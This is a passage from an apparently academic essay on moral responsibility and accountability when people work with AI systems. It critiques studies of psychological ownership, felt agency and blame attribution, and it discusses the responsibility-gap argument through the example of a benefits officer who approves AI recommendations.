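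Developers attributed ownership and responsibility more to themselves than to the AI at the low level, were undecided at the medium level, and attributed them more to the AI at the high level. They also became less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers, but their willingness to accept accountability for production systems, meaning software that people actually use, stayed about the same.

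A developer can think both "this is hardly my code" and "I will answer for it if it fails" without contradiction, because answering for released software is part of her job. The officer may think of her decisions in the same way. The result is still weaker than it may seem, because a study with 30 participants can miss a modest fall in willingness to accept accountability, and because people can easily say they will accept it before anything has gone wrong. Camargo asks whether people would attribute code the same way after a success as after a failure, and points out that the existing programming studies cannot answer this.

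In the other experiment, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (*Delegated Minds*, 2026) had 138 people complete a writing task either manually or with a GPT-based assistant. They measured four things that, according to the theory of psychological ownership, lead people to feel that something is theirs: control over it, investment of oneself in it, knowledge of it, and a match between it and one's self-image. All four were lower with the assistant, as were psychological ownership and perceived responsibility. They report that psychological ownership "fully mediates" the effect on responsibility. On their account, people felt less responsible because the text felt less like their own.

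### Would more ownership mean more responsibility?

If that account is right, a benefits agency could make its officers feel more responsible by making decisions feel more like their own. But a mediation analysis of one experiment does not establish this, because of how it works. It divides the effect of AI use on responsibility into an indirect part, which runs through ownership, and a direct part, which does not:

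total effect = (a × b) + direct effect

Here *a* is the change in ownership when people use AI, and *b* is the difference in responsibility between people in the same condition whose ownership scores differ by one point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant lowers ownership by 2 points and responsibility by 1 point, and that within each condition, people with one more point of ownership report half a point more responsibility. The indirect part is then *a* × *b* = −2 × 0.5 = −1. This equals the total effect, so the direct part is zero. Researchers usually report full mediation when they can distinguish the indirect part from zero but not the direct part.

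Rose and colleagues controlled whether people used the assistant, so *a* can be a causal effect. They did not control how much ownership each person felt, so *b* is only a correlation, which could arise in several ways:

- Ownership makes people feel responsible, as Rose and colleagues believe.
- Knowing the text well makes people feel both that it is theirs and that they should answer for it.
- Conscientious people tend to give higher ratings on both questions.
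- People who feel responsible for a text come to regard it as theirs.

The arithmetic can be the same in all four cases, but raising ownership would raise felt responsibility only in the first. Suppose the agency prints the officer's name on each decision and lets her choose the wording of the letter. She may then feel more ownership of the decisions, but her felt responsibility will not change if it depends instead on how well she knows the file.

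Pinto and colleagues found a hint that students can feel more ownership of code without knowing it better. In 14 pairs, both students answered the survey and one had submitted more of the pair's code changes than the other. In ten of these pairs, the student who had submitted more reported more ownership. But the students who had submitted more did not report significantly better knowledge of the code.

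Ownership can also appear to mediate an effect on responsibility just because the ownership questions already cover responsibility. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) calculated each person's ownership score by averaging ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. The ratings agreed so closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.96) that averaging them was reasonable for their purpose. But using this score to explain a separate rating of responsibility would be partly circular. How much this problem affects Rose and colleagues' result depends on how distinct their ownership and responsibility questions were.

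The word "fully" is also too strong. With 138 people in two conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect.

To test whether ownership matters, researchers would have to give everyone the same AI assistance and randomly vary something that changes ownership but not knowledge, control or effort. They would then measure responsibility with separate questions. Joshi and Vogel's experiment shows why this is difficult. They asked 31 people to write short stories alone or with GPT-3.5, and set a minimum length for the prompt. Ownership, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose with the length of the prompt:

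| How participants produced the story | Average ownership |
|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 |
| Prompt of at least 50 words | 3.90 |
| Prompt of at least 150 words | 4.57 |
| Writing it alone | 6.29 |

So people can feel more ownership while still using AI, up to a point. In a second experiment, prompts of 175 or 200 words produced no more ownership than prompts of 150 words. But the longer prompts in the first experiment also took more thought and led to stories closer to what participants had written. Even if a separate rating of responsibility had also risen, the cause could have been ownership, effort or influence over the story.

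Rose and colleagues provide evidence that an assistant can lower both ownership and felt responsibility, and a causal link between the two is plausible. But they also present ownership as a mechanism that explains the "responsibility gap" in work with AI. In philosophy, a responsibility gap is a harm that someone seems to be needed to answer for, although nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. A writer who feels little responsibility for a text may still be fully accountable for it, so lower ratings on a questionnaire are not a gap of this kind.

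### What people feel and what they owe

Self-reports are good evidence of what people feel if the questions are specific enough. People may still give the answer they think a conscientious professional should give, so it helps if the survey is anonymous and their employer never sees the replies.

Self-reports are less reliable evidence of what people did. Pinto and colleagues compared 15 students' estimates of their own share of the code with labels the students had attached to their changes. The labels recorded whether the students had written or edited any of the code by hand. The estimates and labels were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Some students may have counted having the idea as writing the code, and the labels may have been incomplete.

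Accepting responsibility also doesn't show that a person will act on it. In a study of self-driving cars described in the MIT Sloan Management Review, respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating such a vehicle. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take back control if something went wrong. Similarly, an officer who sincerely says that every decision is her responsibility may have stopped opening the files.

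People cannot settle what they owe by reporting a feeling. Camargo imagines a developer who approves AI-written code without paying close attention. The code divides by zero, the program crashes, and a student cannot enrol. Investigators would need to establish who introduced the error, which checks should have caught it, who owed the student a working service and who must now restore it. They could not answer any of these questions by asking how the developer feels, just as the officer's answers to a questionnaire would not settle what she owes the family.

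## Moral accountability and its conditions

The benefits officer's moral accountability depends on what others can rightly demand of her. A family may demand an answer she does not owe them, or never ask for one they are due. *Holding others responsible* quotes the philosopher Gary Watson's remark that responsibility is a three-part relation in which a person is responsible to others for something. A claim that the officer is accountable is therefore incomplete unless it states what she must answer for and to whom. She might have to answer to her manager for skipping a required check and to the family for their lost income, and she could have a good answer for one but not the other.

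### Attributability, answerability and accountability

In 1996 Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was replying to Susan Wolf, who had argued that it is superficial just to attribute a bad action to someone's "real self". Watson thought such attributions were important. An action is attributable to a person when it comes from their values and so reveals what they care about. Holding people accountable involves making demands on them and reacting badly when they fail to meet those demands, which raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. If someone grew up in conditions that made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others, a cruel act may still reveal bad values, but it may be unfair to blame them for it as harshly as anyone else.

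David Shoemaker added a third kind, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of his later book, matches each kind to what it evaluates:

| Kind of responsibility | What it evaluates | Question about the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Does the approval show that she is callous or careless? |
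| Answerability | Judgement | What reasons did she think justified the approval? |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Did she disregard something the family could demand of her? |

Suppose the officer reads an ambiguous travel record as a sign that the family has moved abroad, and a tribunal later disagrees. She is answerable for her reasoning, and a colleague may criticise it. If the reading was defensible and she took care over it, she did not disregard the family, so they have no grounds for resentment. Now suppose she briefly feels satisfied whenever a payment stops, although she disapproves of the feeling and never lets it affect a decision. On Shoemaker's view, this feeling can reflect on her character even if she has no reasons for it that she could defend.

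Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, in a reply to Shoemaker that shares his paper's title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary. She is privately disappointed, and Shoemaker takes this to show that George is answerable but not accountable. In a second example, George has affairs and Martha attacks him with a golf club, which Shoemaker takes to show that he is accountable. Smith changes the flower example so that Martha loses her temper and tells George that she dislikes carnations. Nothing about George or his conduct has changed, so her outburst cannot have given him a new kind of responsibility. Smith concludes that the flower and affair cases differ in how serious George's failure is.

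This is a good objection to sorting kinds of responsibility by how people react. But a version of Watson's point about fairness still holds, because some reactions burden the officer much more than others. Asking her to explain an approval takes a few minutes and needs little justification, whereas she could lose her home if she is dismissed, so dismissal needs much stronger grounds.

### Answering to a forum

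The relationship between actor and forum that Mark Bovens describes is an institutional arrangement. The forum hears the actor's explanation, can ask questions and can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The officer is accountable in this sense if the family can appeal to a tribunal that can demand her reasons, criticise her and report her to her employer. However careless she was in approving the decision, she is not accountable in this sense if the agency never passes complaints on to her.

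An observer can establish whether such an arrangement exists without judging the officer morally. Moral accountability provides a standard for assessing the arrangement. A tribunal that sanctions an officer who did nothing wrong treats her unjustly, and an agency that gives families nobody to complain to lets careless officers avoid giving an answer they owe.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, which go back to Aristotle. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and she must have known what she was doing or been in a position to know. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) illustrates the control condition with a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia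 of Philosophy illustrates the knowledge condition with someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect, and who therefore may not be to blame for it.

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio combines these ideas in the principle that a person who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and she meets the knowledge conditions. Under this principle, whether the officer is responsible for the family's loss of income depends on whether she was responsible for approving the file without opening it, whether this caused the loss, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that it might. Measuring her contribution is a separate problem.

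The principle does not specify how much control is enough. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) borrows a distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which is partial or indirect, and argues that weak control is enough for responsibility. This fits ordinary judgements. A dog's owner cannot fully control the dog, but if she leaves the gate open and it bites someone, the victim can rightly blame her. Similarly, the officer cannot control what the software recommends, but she has some control over what happens to the family as long as she can reject the recommendation.

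### Four hard cases

**She had ten seconds per file.** At that rate, she decides 2,880 files in an eight-hour day. She can read the recommendation and the short reason, but cannot compare them with the family's records. Her control therefore depends on the kind of error. If the error was in those records, she had no real opportunity to find it and is not to blame for missing it. If the reason on the screen named a different family, ten seconds may have been enough to notice. If she must tick a box that says "I have reviewed this file", she may also have to answer for making a statement she knows is false 2,880 times a day without telling anyone. How far she is to blame for that depends on how risky it was to object. The managers who set the pace have to answer for the errors that it made impossible to catch.

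**She could have checked but did not.** She had twenty minutes, the record proving the family's entitlement was one click away, and her instructions were to open it. Her ignorance of the error is no excuse because she could and should have known about it, which makes this the clearest case for blame.

What she should answer for is less clear if the check would have revealed nothing, because her neglect then made no difference to the family. Two officers might skip the same check, one on a file with an error that the check would have revealed and the other on a correct file. Philosophers disagree about whether such luck affects blame. Some would blame the first officer more, because a family lost its income through her neglect. Others would blame both equally because they were equally careless, although only the first has a loss to answer for. An agency that accepts the second view should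 audit files for skipped checks and treat both officers alike, without waiting for a family to complain.

She compared every record she could see and was still wrong, because an employer had sent in false payroll data. Khomkhunsorn uses the term "blameless harm" for cases in which a person does not intend harm, is neither negligent nor reckless, and cannot control the accident that causes it. The family can still ask her to explain what happened, and she has a good explanation. Whether she should feel regret is a separate question from whether the family may blame her.

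**She had no power to refuse.** Her screen has only an "approve" button, and a file she leaves alone goes through anyway. Hieronymi (2019) sets out Watson's argument that being responsible exposes a person to demands and sanctions, which are fair only if the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid them. Hieronymi discusses a much more general worry, that nobody ever has such an opportunity because history and environment produce everything people think and do. The fairness requirement applies to the officer even if that worry is unfounded. She could avoid approving files only by resigning. That is a lot to ask over one doubtful file, but less to ask if she knows that the scheme is wrongly impoverishing thousands of families.

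A variant of this case shows why powerlessness does not always excuse people. Suppose the officer this time has a "refuse" button but does not know that the software would override any refusal. She approves the file because she despises people who claim benefits. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt used similar examples to argue that people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided, provided they acted for their own reasons. Critics doubt that such examples remove every alternative, and this officer could at least have clicked "refuse". Either way, she is to blame for approving the file out of contempt, even though the family would have lost the money anyway.

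### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Sometimes a person's own earlier action is the only reason she lacks control when harm occurs. Khomkhunsorn describes a driver who kills a pedestrian but is not to blame, because someone had secretly drugged the driver's drink. A driver who knowingly gets drunk is to blame for a similar death, even if he had no more control at the moment of the crash, because he had control when he chose to drink and could foresee the danger. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning tracing.

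Tracing accountability to an earlier choice explains why an officer who sets her queue to approve everything and goes on leave is accountable for the payments that stop while she is away. If an officer misses an error because she had only ten seconds to check, the relevant earlier choice may instead be her manager's. In each case, the earlier choice must itself meet the conditions of control and knowledge.

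This requirement is hard to apply to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Suppose the software is right about 400 files in a row, and the officer reads each file a little less carefully than the one before. When an error finally comes, she no longer notices the signs. Aristotle thought that people can be responsible for carelessness that results from their earlier choices. But the officer may never have decided to stop paying attention, and she may not have foreseen where the habit would lead. Tracing supports blaming her if her training warned her about the habit and taught her how to resist it, and blaming the agency if it knew about the problem and said nothing.

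### Does accountability require an experience of agency?

Neither condition requires a sense of agency. Control depends on what the officer was able to do, and knowledge depends on what she knew or could have found out. If she deliberately leaves a file unopened until the software acts on it, she meets both conditions without any particular experience of stopping the payment. Smith makes the related point that a person can be answerable, meaning that others can ask her to justify what she did, even if she never consciously thought about her reasons or doesn't remember them.

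The best objection is that awareness of acting may be part of control. To guide an action, a person has to keep track of what she is doing so that she can notice a mistake and stop. A sleepwalker who opens a door lacks this kind of control. If working with AI weakens people's awareness that they are acting, it might also weaken their control, which would make them less accountable. Khomkhunsorn includes experience in the definition of accountability, so that being accountable means experiencing an action as one's own and then being obliged to explain it. On this definition, an "accountability gap" occurs when people fail to see the results of an AI system's operations as theirs.

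Control requires the officer to know what she is doing, but she can know this without feeling it strongly. If she knows that clicking "approve" stops a family's income and she can choose not to click, she can guide her action even when her feeling of agency is faint. If she became so absorbed in the rhythm of clicking that she did not notice approving a file, she did lack control at that moment. The lost control, rather than the missing feeling, would then excuse her, and only if it did not trace back to an earlier choice of hers. The objection therefore shows that a missing experience can be evidence of missing control, but not that the experience is a third condition.

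Defining accountability by experience would also let people escape it by distancing themselves from what they do. Khomkhunsorn cites the idea that automation can create a "moral buffer" that allows this distancing. Under that definition, an officer who distanced herself enough to stop experiencing an action as her own would not have to explain it. It makes more sense to say that she still owes an explanation but is less likely to realise it. Khomkhunsorn is right to worry about this, which would be a serious practical problem, but it is a failure of felt responsibility.

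### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He wrote of a growing class of machine actions where "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. With the steps that later writers make explicit, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
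2. A machine that learns changes its behaviour as it operates, so its makers and users cannot sufficiently control or foresee some of its actions.
3. Therefore no human being is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Some of this harm nevertheless calls for someone to be responsible.
6. Therefore there is a responsibility gap.

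Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or give up its usual way of assigning responsibility. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and that it would also be unjust to blame the commanding officer.

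Critics dispute several of these steps. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, so the second premise doesn't rule out their responsibility. If weak control is enough, as Khomkhunsorn argues, the first premise is also too strict when "enough control" means full and direct control. Daniel Tigard (2020) argues that there is no gap because moral practices can adapt to new technology. This is plausible for future harm, since a society can decide that whoever deploys a system must answer for it, but less convincing for harm that has already happened, because a new rule cannot show that someone was at fault before it existed.

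The fifth premise is also open to doubt, since some harm is nobody's fault. Supporters of the argument can reply that somebody must be to blame when a machine kills people or violates their dignity, but the seriousness of a harm does not show that anybody did wrong. It may be a reason to make some organisation responsible in advance for explaining such harm and compensating the victims.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, which Kneer and Christen summarise. In the officer's case, they would be:

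- **Culpability gap:** a payment stops wrongly, and nobody deserves blame or legal liability for it.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved cannot understand or explain why the software recommended stopping the payment.
- **Public accountability gap:** the family cannot get an explanation from the agency.
- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who build or use the software are not aware, able or motivated enough to do what they ought to do about it.

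Here "accountability" refers only to explanations, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere. Separating the gaps is useful because they need different remedies. Software that gives clear reasons might help the officer explain a decision without showing that anyone was to blame for it. Khomkhunsorn concludes that there is ultimately no culpability gap, but that the gaps in accountability and active responsibility are real and urgent.

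### What changes when a person approves each output

Suppose an officer must approve each decision to stop a payment. Her approval does not affect the first premise, which is a general principle about responsibility, or the fourth, because it doesn't turn the software into a moral agent. The second may still be true of the software, but it no longer implies that nobody is responsible. The officer does not need to foresee what the software will recommend if she can recognise a bad recommendation and refuse it.

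If she lacks the time, information or power to do this, her approval does not make her responsible, but somebody else may be. Suppose tests show that 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong, and the agency expects to act on 10,000 of them. Its managers can't foresee which families will wrongly lose money, but they can foresee that about 500 will if nobody catches the errors. If they go ahead without giving officers a workable way to check the recommendations, they have enough control and knowledge to be accountable for the result.

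A culpability gap would therefore arise only if the officer could not have prevented the error and nobody else could reasonably have foreseen or prevented it. Even then, the harm might be blameless. Gaps in explanation are more persistent. An officer who approved every output may still be unable to explain any of them to a family, and her agency may have a complete record of her clicks but not know why the software chose those files.

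### Whom onlookers blame

Shoemaker (2017) reports an argument by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a whole community can blame people who are not accountable. If a society held people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible for their actions, it would be wrong to do so, even if all its members agreed. The people surveyed in studies of AI and blame could be wrong in the same way.

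*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) tested eight meanings of "responsible", counting blame and praise as one. It used real bail cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts had used a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS. In one experiment, 200 people judged human and AI advisers whose advice a judge had followed. In the other, 194 judged human and AI decision-makers. Each participant read about eight defendants and rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The table shows how much higher the ratings were for humans than for AI.

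| Statement about the adviser or decision-maker | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the skills needed | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has this as its task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should ensure the right result | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02* |
| Caused the result | 0.12* | 0.09* |
| Should be blamed | 0.11* | 0.03* |
| Should be praised | 0.13* | 0.46 |
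| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12* | −0.05* |

*Not statistically significant.

Participants thus assigned more of the duties to humans but did not clearly blame them more. A single question about "responsibility" would not have shown this difference. Participants agreed most strongly that advisers and decision-makers, human or AI, should justify themselves. But participants did not rate the judge who had followed the advice, and the judge's position is most like the officer's.

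*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) examined how people judge the responsibility of someone who uses an AI system. In the main study, 746 people each read one story about a driver approaching a junction in poor visibility. An AI assistant was either on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. In the crash stories, the driver's rating was 28 points lower when the assistant was on, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The driver was still rated 68 points above the assistant. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate, and participants assigned it some responsibility even though they described it as a tool.

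A follow-up with 194 people used only crash stories and replaced the assistant with a warning system without AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility is shared with AI but not with a purely mechanical tool. The tool's rating supports this, since it did not rise when the tool was on. But the driver's rating was 17 points lower with the tool on, and the 95% confidence interval, from about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. Although the effect was not significant in their statistical model, the data do not show that only AI reduces the blame on a driver. Some of the 28-point drop may come from having any warning system at all.

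The study closest to the officer's work is *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026). It assigned 300 adults, 100 per version, to read one of three versions of a scenario in which a legal decision had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants then rated how responsible a fictional human reviewer and the AI system were, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

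| Role of the AI system | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommends a decision, which the reviewer can inspect and change | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis, while the reviewer looks for obvious procedural errors and confirms | 3.87 | 4.76 |

If onlookers judge the officer in the same way, they will hold her less responsible as the software does more of the work. That might be reasonable, since the reviewer in the last version had less opportunity to find the error and participants may have been applying the control condition. Or they may have excused the reviewer just for leaving the work to a machine. The study can't separate these explanations, because the versions changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene at once. The responsibility score also averaged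 answers about legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent errors and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. A reviewer could deserve a high rating on some of these and a low one on others.

Even a clear majority would not settle whom people ought to blame. Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's, in which either a human or an AI pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. On average, participants rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, although philosophers broadly agree that such systems should not be blamed. Participants also held the commander more responsible for sending an AI pilot than a human one. If majority opinion proved that the commander deserves more blame, it would also prove that the machine deserves some.

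Onlookers' judgements also change with the outcome. In the study by Longin and colleagues, the active AI assistant's responsibility rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver crashed. If the warning was equally good in both stories, the difference reflects what the driver did with it. People who judge this way might give the officer's software much of the credit for correctly stopped payments and give her most of the blame for wrongly stopped ones. To decide whether she deserves that blame, a tribunal would have to ask how long she had, what she could see on her screen and what would have happened if she had refused.

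## Experiments in which the measures diverge

When people act with a machine, measures of their feeling of agency, judgement of agency and felt responsibility do not always change together. Four studies report such differences, each in a different setting: participants instructed a computer, shared a task with an artificial partner, decided with input from an AI system whether to attack, or chose from options that a system had narrowed. The evidence is much better for some of these differences than for others. None of the studies measured moral accountability.

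### Instructing a computer

Didion and colleagues modelled their experiments on a study of human pairs by Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), *Action and perception in social contexts*. In that study, a "leader" pressed a key to trigger a tone, which signalled a "follower" to press another key. In one of the two experiments, the follower's key press also triggered a tone. Both people estimated the same intervals, and Pfister and colleagues counted shorter estimates by the leader than by the follower as binding. Leaders showed binding for their own tone and for the follower's key press, but not for the follower's tone.

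Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Their first experiment ran online and yielded usable data from 35 people. Participants pressed an arrow key to choose a direction or the space bar to let the computer choose. They then heard a beep, a synthetic voice announced the direction, and a square moved that way. After each trial, they estimated the interval before the beep, the voice or the movement.

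The second experiment, with 47 people, used the game in which a character wins or loses points. It had no beep, so the computer responded directly to the key press. This time participants also rated their agency from 0 to 4, answering the question "To which extent do you feel like you caused the character to move". They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and had not when the computer had chosen it.

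The interval estimates showed a different pattern. After a statistical adjustment, they averaged 42 milliseconds (ms) below zero between key press and voice, and 31 ms above zero between voice and movement. Only the first figure differed significantly from zero. Didion and colleagues concluded that participants felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome.

The adjustment makes the second half of that conclusion doubtful. People tend to underestimate long intervals more than short ones, so the researchers first used a straight line to predict each error from the length of the interval. They then analysed what the prediction left over, which statisticians call the residual:

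residual = (estimated interval − true interval) − predicted error

Fitting such a line in the usual way makes the residuals average zero across all the trials used. A residual of zero therefore represents the participants' average error, which may be far from accurate timing. If the residuals for one of two intervals are negative on average, those for the other must be positive. The figures of −42 and +31 are roughly equal and opposite, as this predicts.

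Suppose, with invented numbers, that two intervals both last 450 ms and that participants estimate them at 300 ms and 370 ms. The errors are −150 ms and −80 ms, and subtracting their average of −115 ms leaves residuals of −35 ms and +35 ms. Participants underestimated both intervals, but testing the residuals against zero would suggest that only the first seemed shorter than it was.

Didion and colleagues report that the unadjusted errors in their first experiment showed a similar pattern, but unadjusted errors don't measure binding either. A claim about binding requires a comparison with a suitable baseline, as the methods commentary *The sense of agency in near and far space* points out. Here, participants could have watched the computer start the sequence by itself and estimated the same intervals. Without that comparison, the results support a difference between the two intervals, but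 not the absence of binding for the final outcome.

Even the difference has other possible explanations. The first interval began with the participant's own movement and the second with a spoken word, which may be harder to time than a key press. The character also moved 500 to 1,300 ms after the key press, and the voice came in between. Pfister and colleagues had already suggested that delay and intervening events might explain why their leaders showed no binding for the follower's tone.

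Because the second interval began with the computer's voice, it tested whether participants experienced the computer's action as if it were their own. It may have missed a sense of having brought about the result through the computer. For example, a benefits officer who tells an AI system to stop a payment might feel that she stopped it without experiencing each of the software's steps as her own action.

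The effect of specific instructions is better evidence that the measures diverge, because it comes from comparing the same interval in two conditions and doesn't depend on a passive baseline. Choosing the direction greatly changed the agency participants reported and had no detectable effect on their interval estimates, although an experiment with 47 people could have missed a small effect.

The wording of the agency question matters too. Nothing moved until participants pressed a key, so in one sense they caused the movement in both conditions. When they said they had not caused it, they were apparently thinking about who chose the direction. They gave low ratings even when a random move won points, so the result of the move doesn't explain their answers. Similarly, an officer who tells a system to "deal with this queue" may sincerely deny having stopped a payment that would have continued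 without her instruction.

### A partner that can also act

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, studied joint control with a circle that grew on the screen until it turned red. Participants lost points on every trial, the fewest if they pressed the space bar to stop the circle just in time and the most if nobody stopped it. They worked alone in some blocks of trials and with a partner called Bobby in others. Bobby was a smiling face that the researchers introduced as an artificial agent. It was run by a simple program that stopped the circle on 30% of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

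When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded immediately, and the circle turned green 600 to 1,000 ms later (750 to 1,250 ms in the second experiment). Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought this interval had lasted, and rated their control over the outcome on a slider from 1 to 100. The second experiment added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. Le and colleagues analysed only the trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves.

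The table shows the average control ratings and the length of the reproduced interval as a proportion of the true one. A lower proportion means stronger binding.

| Condition | Control, first experiment (123 people) | Interval, first experiment | Control, second experiment (102 people) | Interval, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | – | – | 69.7 | 0.87 |
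| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 62.0 | 0.84 |

In both experiments, participants reported less control but showed stronger binding when Bobby could act than when they were alone. If binding measures the feeling of agency, that feeling increased while the judgement of control decreased.

The experiments give strong evidence for the fall in control but not for the rise in binding. Le and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. By convention, a value above 3 supports a difference, one below one third supports no difference, and anything between is inconclusive. For control, the Bayes factor was 7.5 in the first experiment and over 1,000 with both experiments combined. For binding, it was 2.3 in the first experiment and only reached 3 with both. Conventional significance tests were more favourable (p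 = 0.008 and p = 0.005), so the effect on binding may well be real, but it is small.

Le and colleagues also conclude that binding became stronger because Bobby could act, and that his mere presence was not enough. They base this on a significant difference in binding between working alone and working with an active Bobby, and no significant difference between working alone and having Bobby watch. *The sense of agency in near and far space* warns against this kind of inference, because one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that two conditions differ from each other. The direct comparison between an active and a watching Bobby found no significant difference in binding, and its Bayes factor of 0.33 slightly favoured no difference. For reported control, the same comparison gave a Bayes factor of 500. Bobby's ability to act therefore clearly affected how much control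 participants reported, but the study does not show that it affected their binding.

The lower control ratings may also have been partly accurate. Participants who worked alone and did nothing were certain to lose the maximum number of points, whereas Bobby, when present, might prevent that loss. Pressing the key therefore made slightly less difference to the expected result with Bobby present. But participants did not use the slider to rate their influence precisely. In the first experiment, they rated their control over a circle that they could only watch at 32 out of 100 on average.

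Press coverage presented this result about control as one about responsibility. PsyPost reported that participants "consciously felt less responsible for the outcome", but participants gave their ratings only on a slider labelled from "No Control" to "Full Control". The paper describes explicit measures as reflecting "the conscious attribution of responsibility", which encourages this reading. PsyPost also wrote of "unconscious brain activity", although the researchers inferred the implicit effect from how long people held down a key.

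The distinction also matters in an office. If software sometimes stops payments without asking the benefits officer, she may feel less in control of the queue than before and therefore more responsible for watching it.

### Input on a decision to attack

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets acting as drone operators made the final decision. The experiment combined three types of trial, only one of which raised a moral problem, with three blocks: no AI support, an aggressive AI and a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in morally challenging situations.

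The experiment measured agency implicitly and responsibility by self-report. Cadets reported less responsibility in blocks with either AI than in blocks without AI. Implicit agency was higher in morally challenging trials than in other trials, so this difference does not show that AI raised the feeling of agency.

Suppose, for example, that without AI, implicit agency is 20 in moral trials and 10 in other trials, and that with AI it is 15 and 5. Implicit agency would be higher in moral trials, as in the experiment, but AI would lower it, just as it lowers responsibility, so the two measures would agree about the effect of AI. To show that they diverge, researchers would have to compare the implicit measure between the AI and no-AI blocks, preferably within the moral trials.

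The rise in moral trials fits the finding of Moretto and colleagues that people show stronger binding when their actions have moral consequences. If that holds in a benefits office, stopping a family's income may produce a stronger feeling of agency than correcting a spelling mistake, with or without AI.

The fall in responsibility is the result that concerns AI, and it occurred whether the system was aggressive or conservative. An organization should not assume, then, that software that recommends caution will leave its officers' felt responsibility intact. However, the AI did influence the cadets' decisions, so those who felt less responsible may have been partly right. Cadets are also training for a profession with a strict chain of command, which could affect how readily they assign responsibility elsewhere.

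### Fewer options and an unavoidable crash

In an experiment, Faas and colleagues controlled whether participants could have prevented the harm and compared this with participants' felt responsibility. They did not measure the feeling of agency.

In ten videos, each showing the delivery drone in a critical situation, the simulated AI system left each of the 274 participants six, four, two or one action to choose from. In the first nine, exactly one action would save the drone, and participants could always select it. In the tenth, no action would save the drone, although some looked plausible. Everyone therefore experienced at least one crash, and afterwards rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

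Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six actions. Those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The single-action group also felt less able to foresee, understand or prevent the crash, and felt less strongly that they had caused it.

No participant in any group could have saved the drone. The differences in felt responsibility therefore reflected how much choice people seemed to have, not their actual power to save it. Participants with several options reasonably but wrongly believed that a different choice would have worked, because one of the actions had always worked before. Similarly, an officer with a "refuse" button that secretly does nothing might feel as responsible as an officer whose refusals take effect.

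The groups differed in their past mistakes as well as in the number of options they had. In the first nine videos, the only action available to the single-option group was always the right one. The other groups made significantly more mistakes, and after each crash they received an explanation of what had gone wrong. By the tenth video, they had crashed the drone through their own errors more often, which may have made them more likely to blame themselves. The single-option group had more reason to think that the system had failed. Adding a group with several options that all worked would help separate the effect of choice from that of past mistakes.

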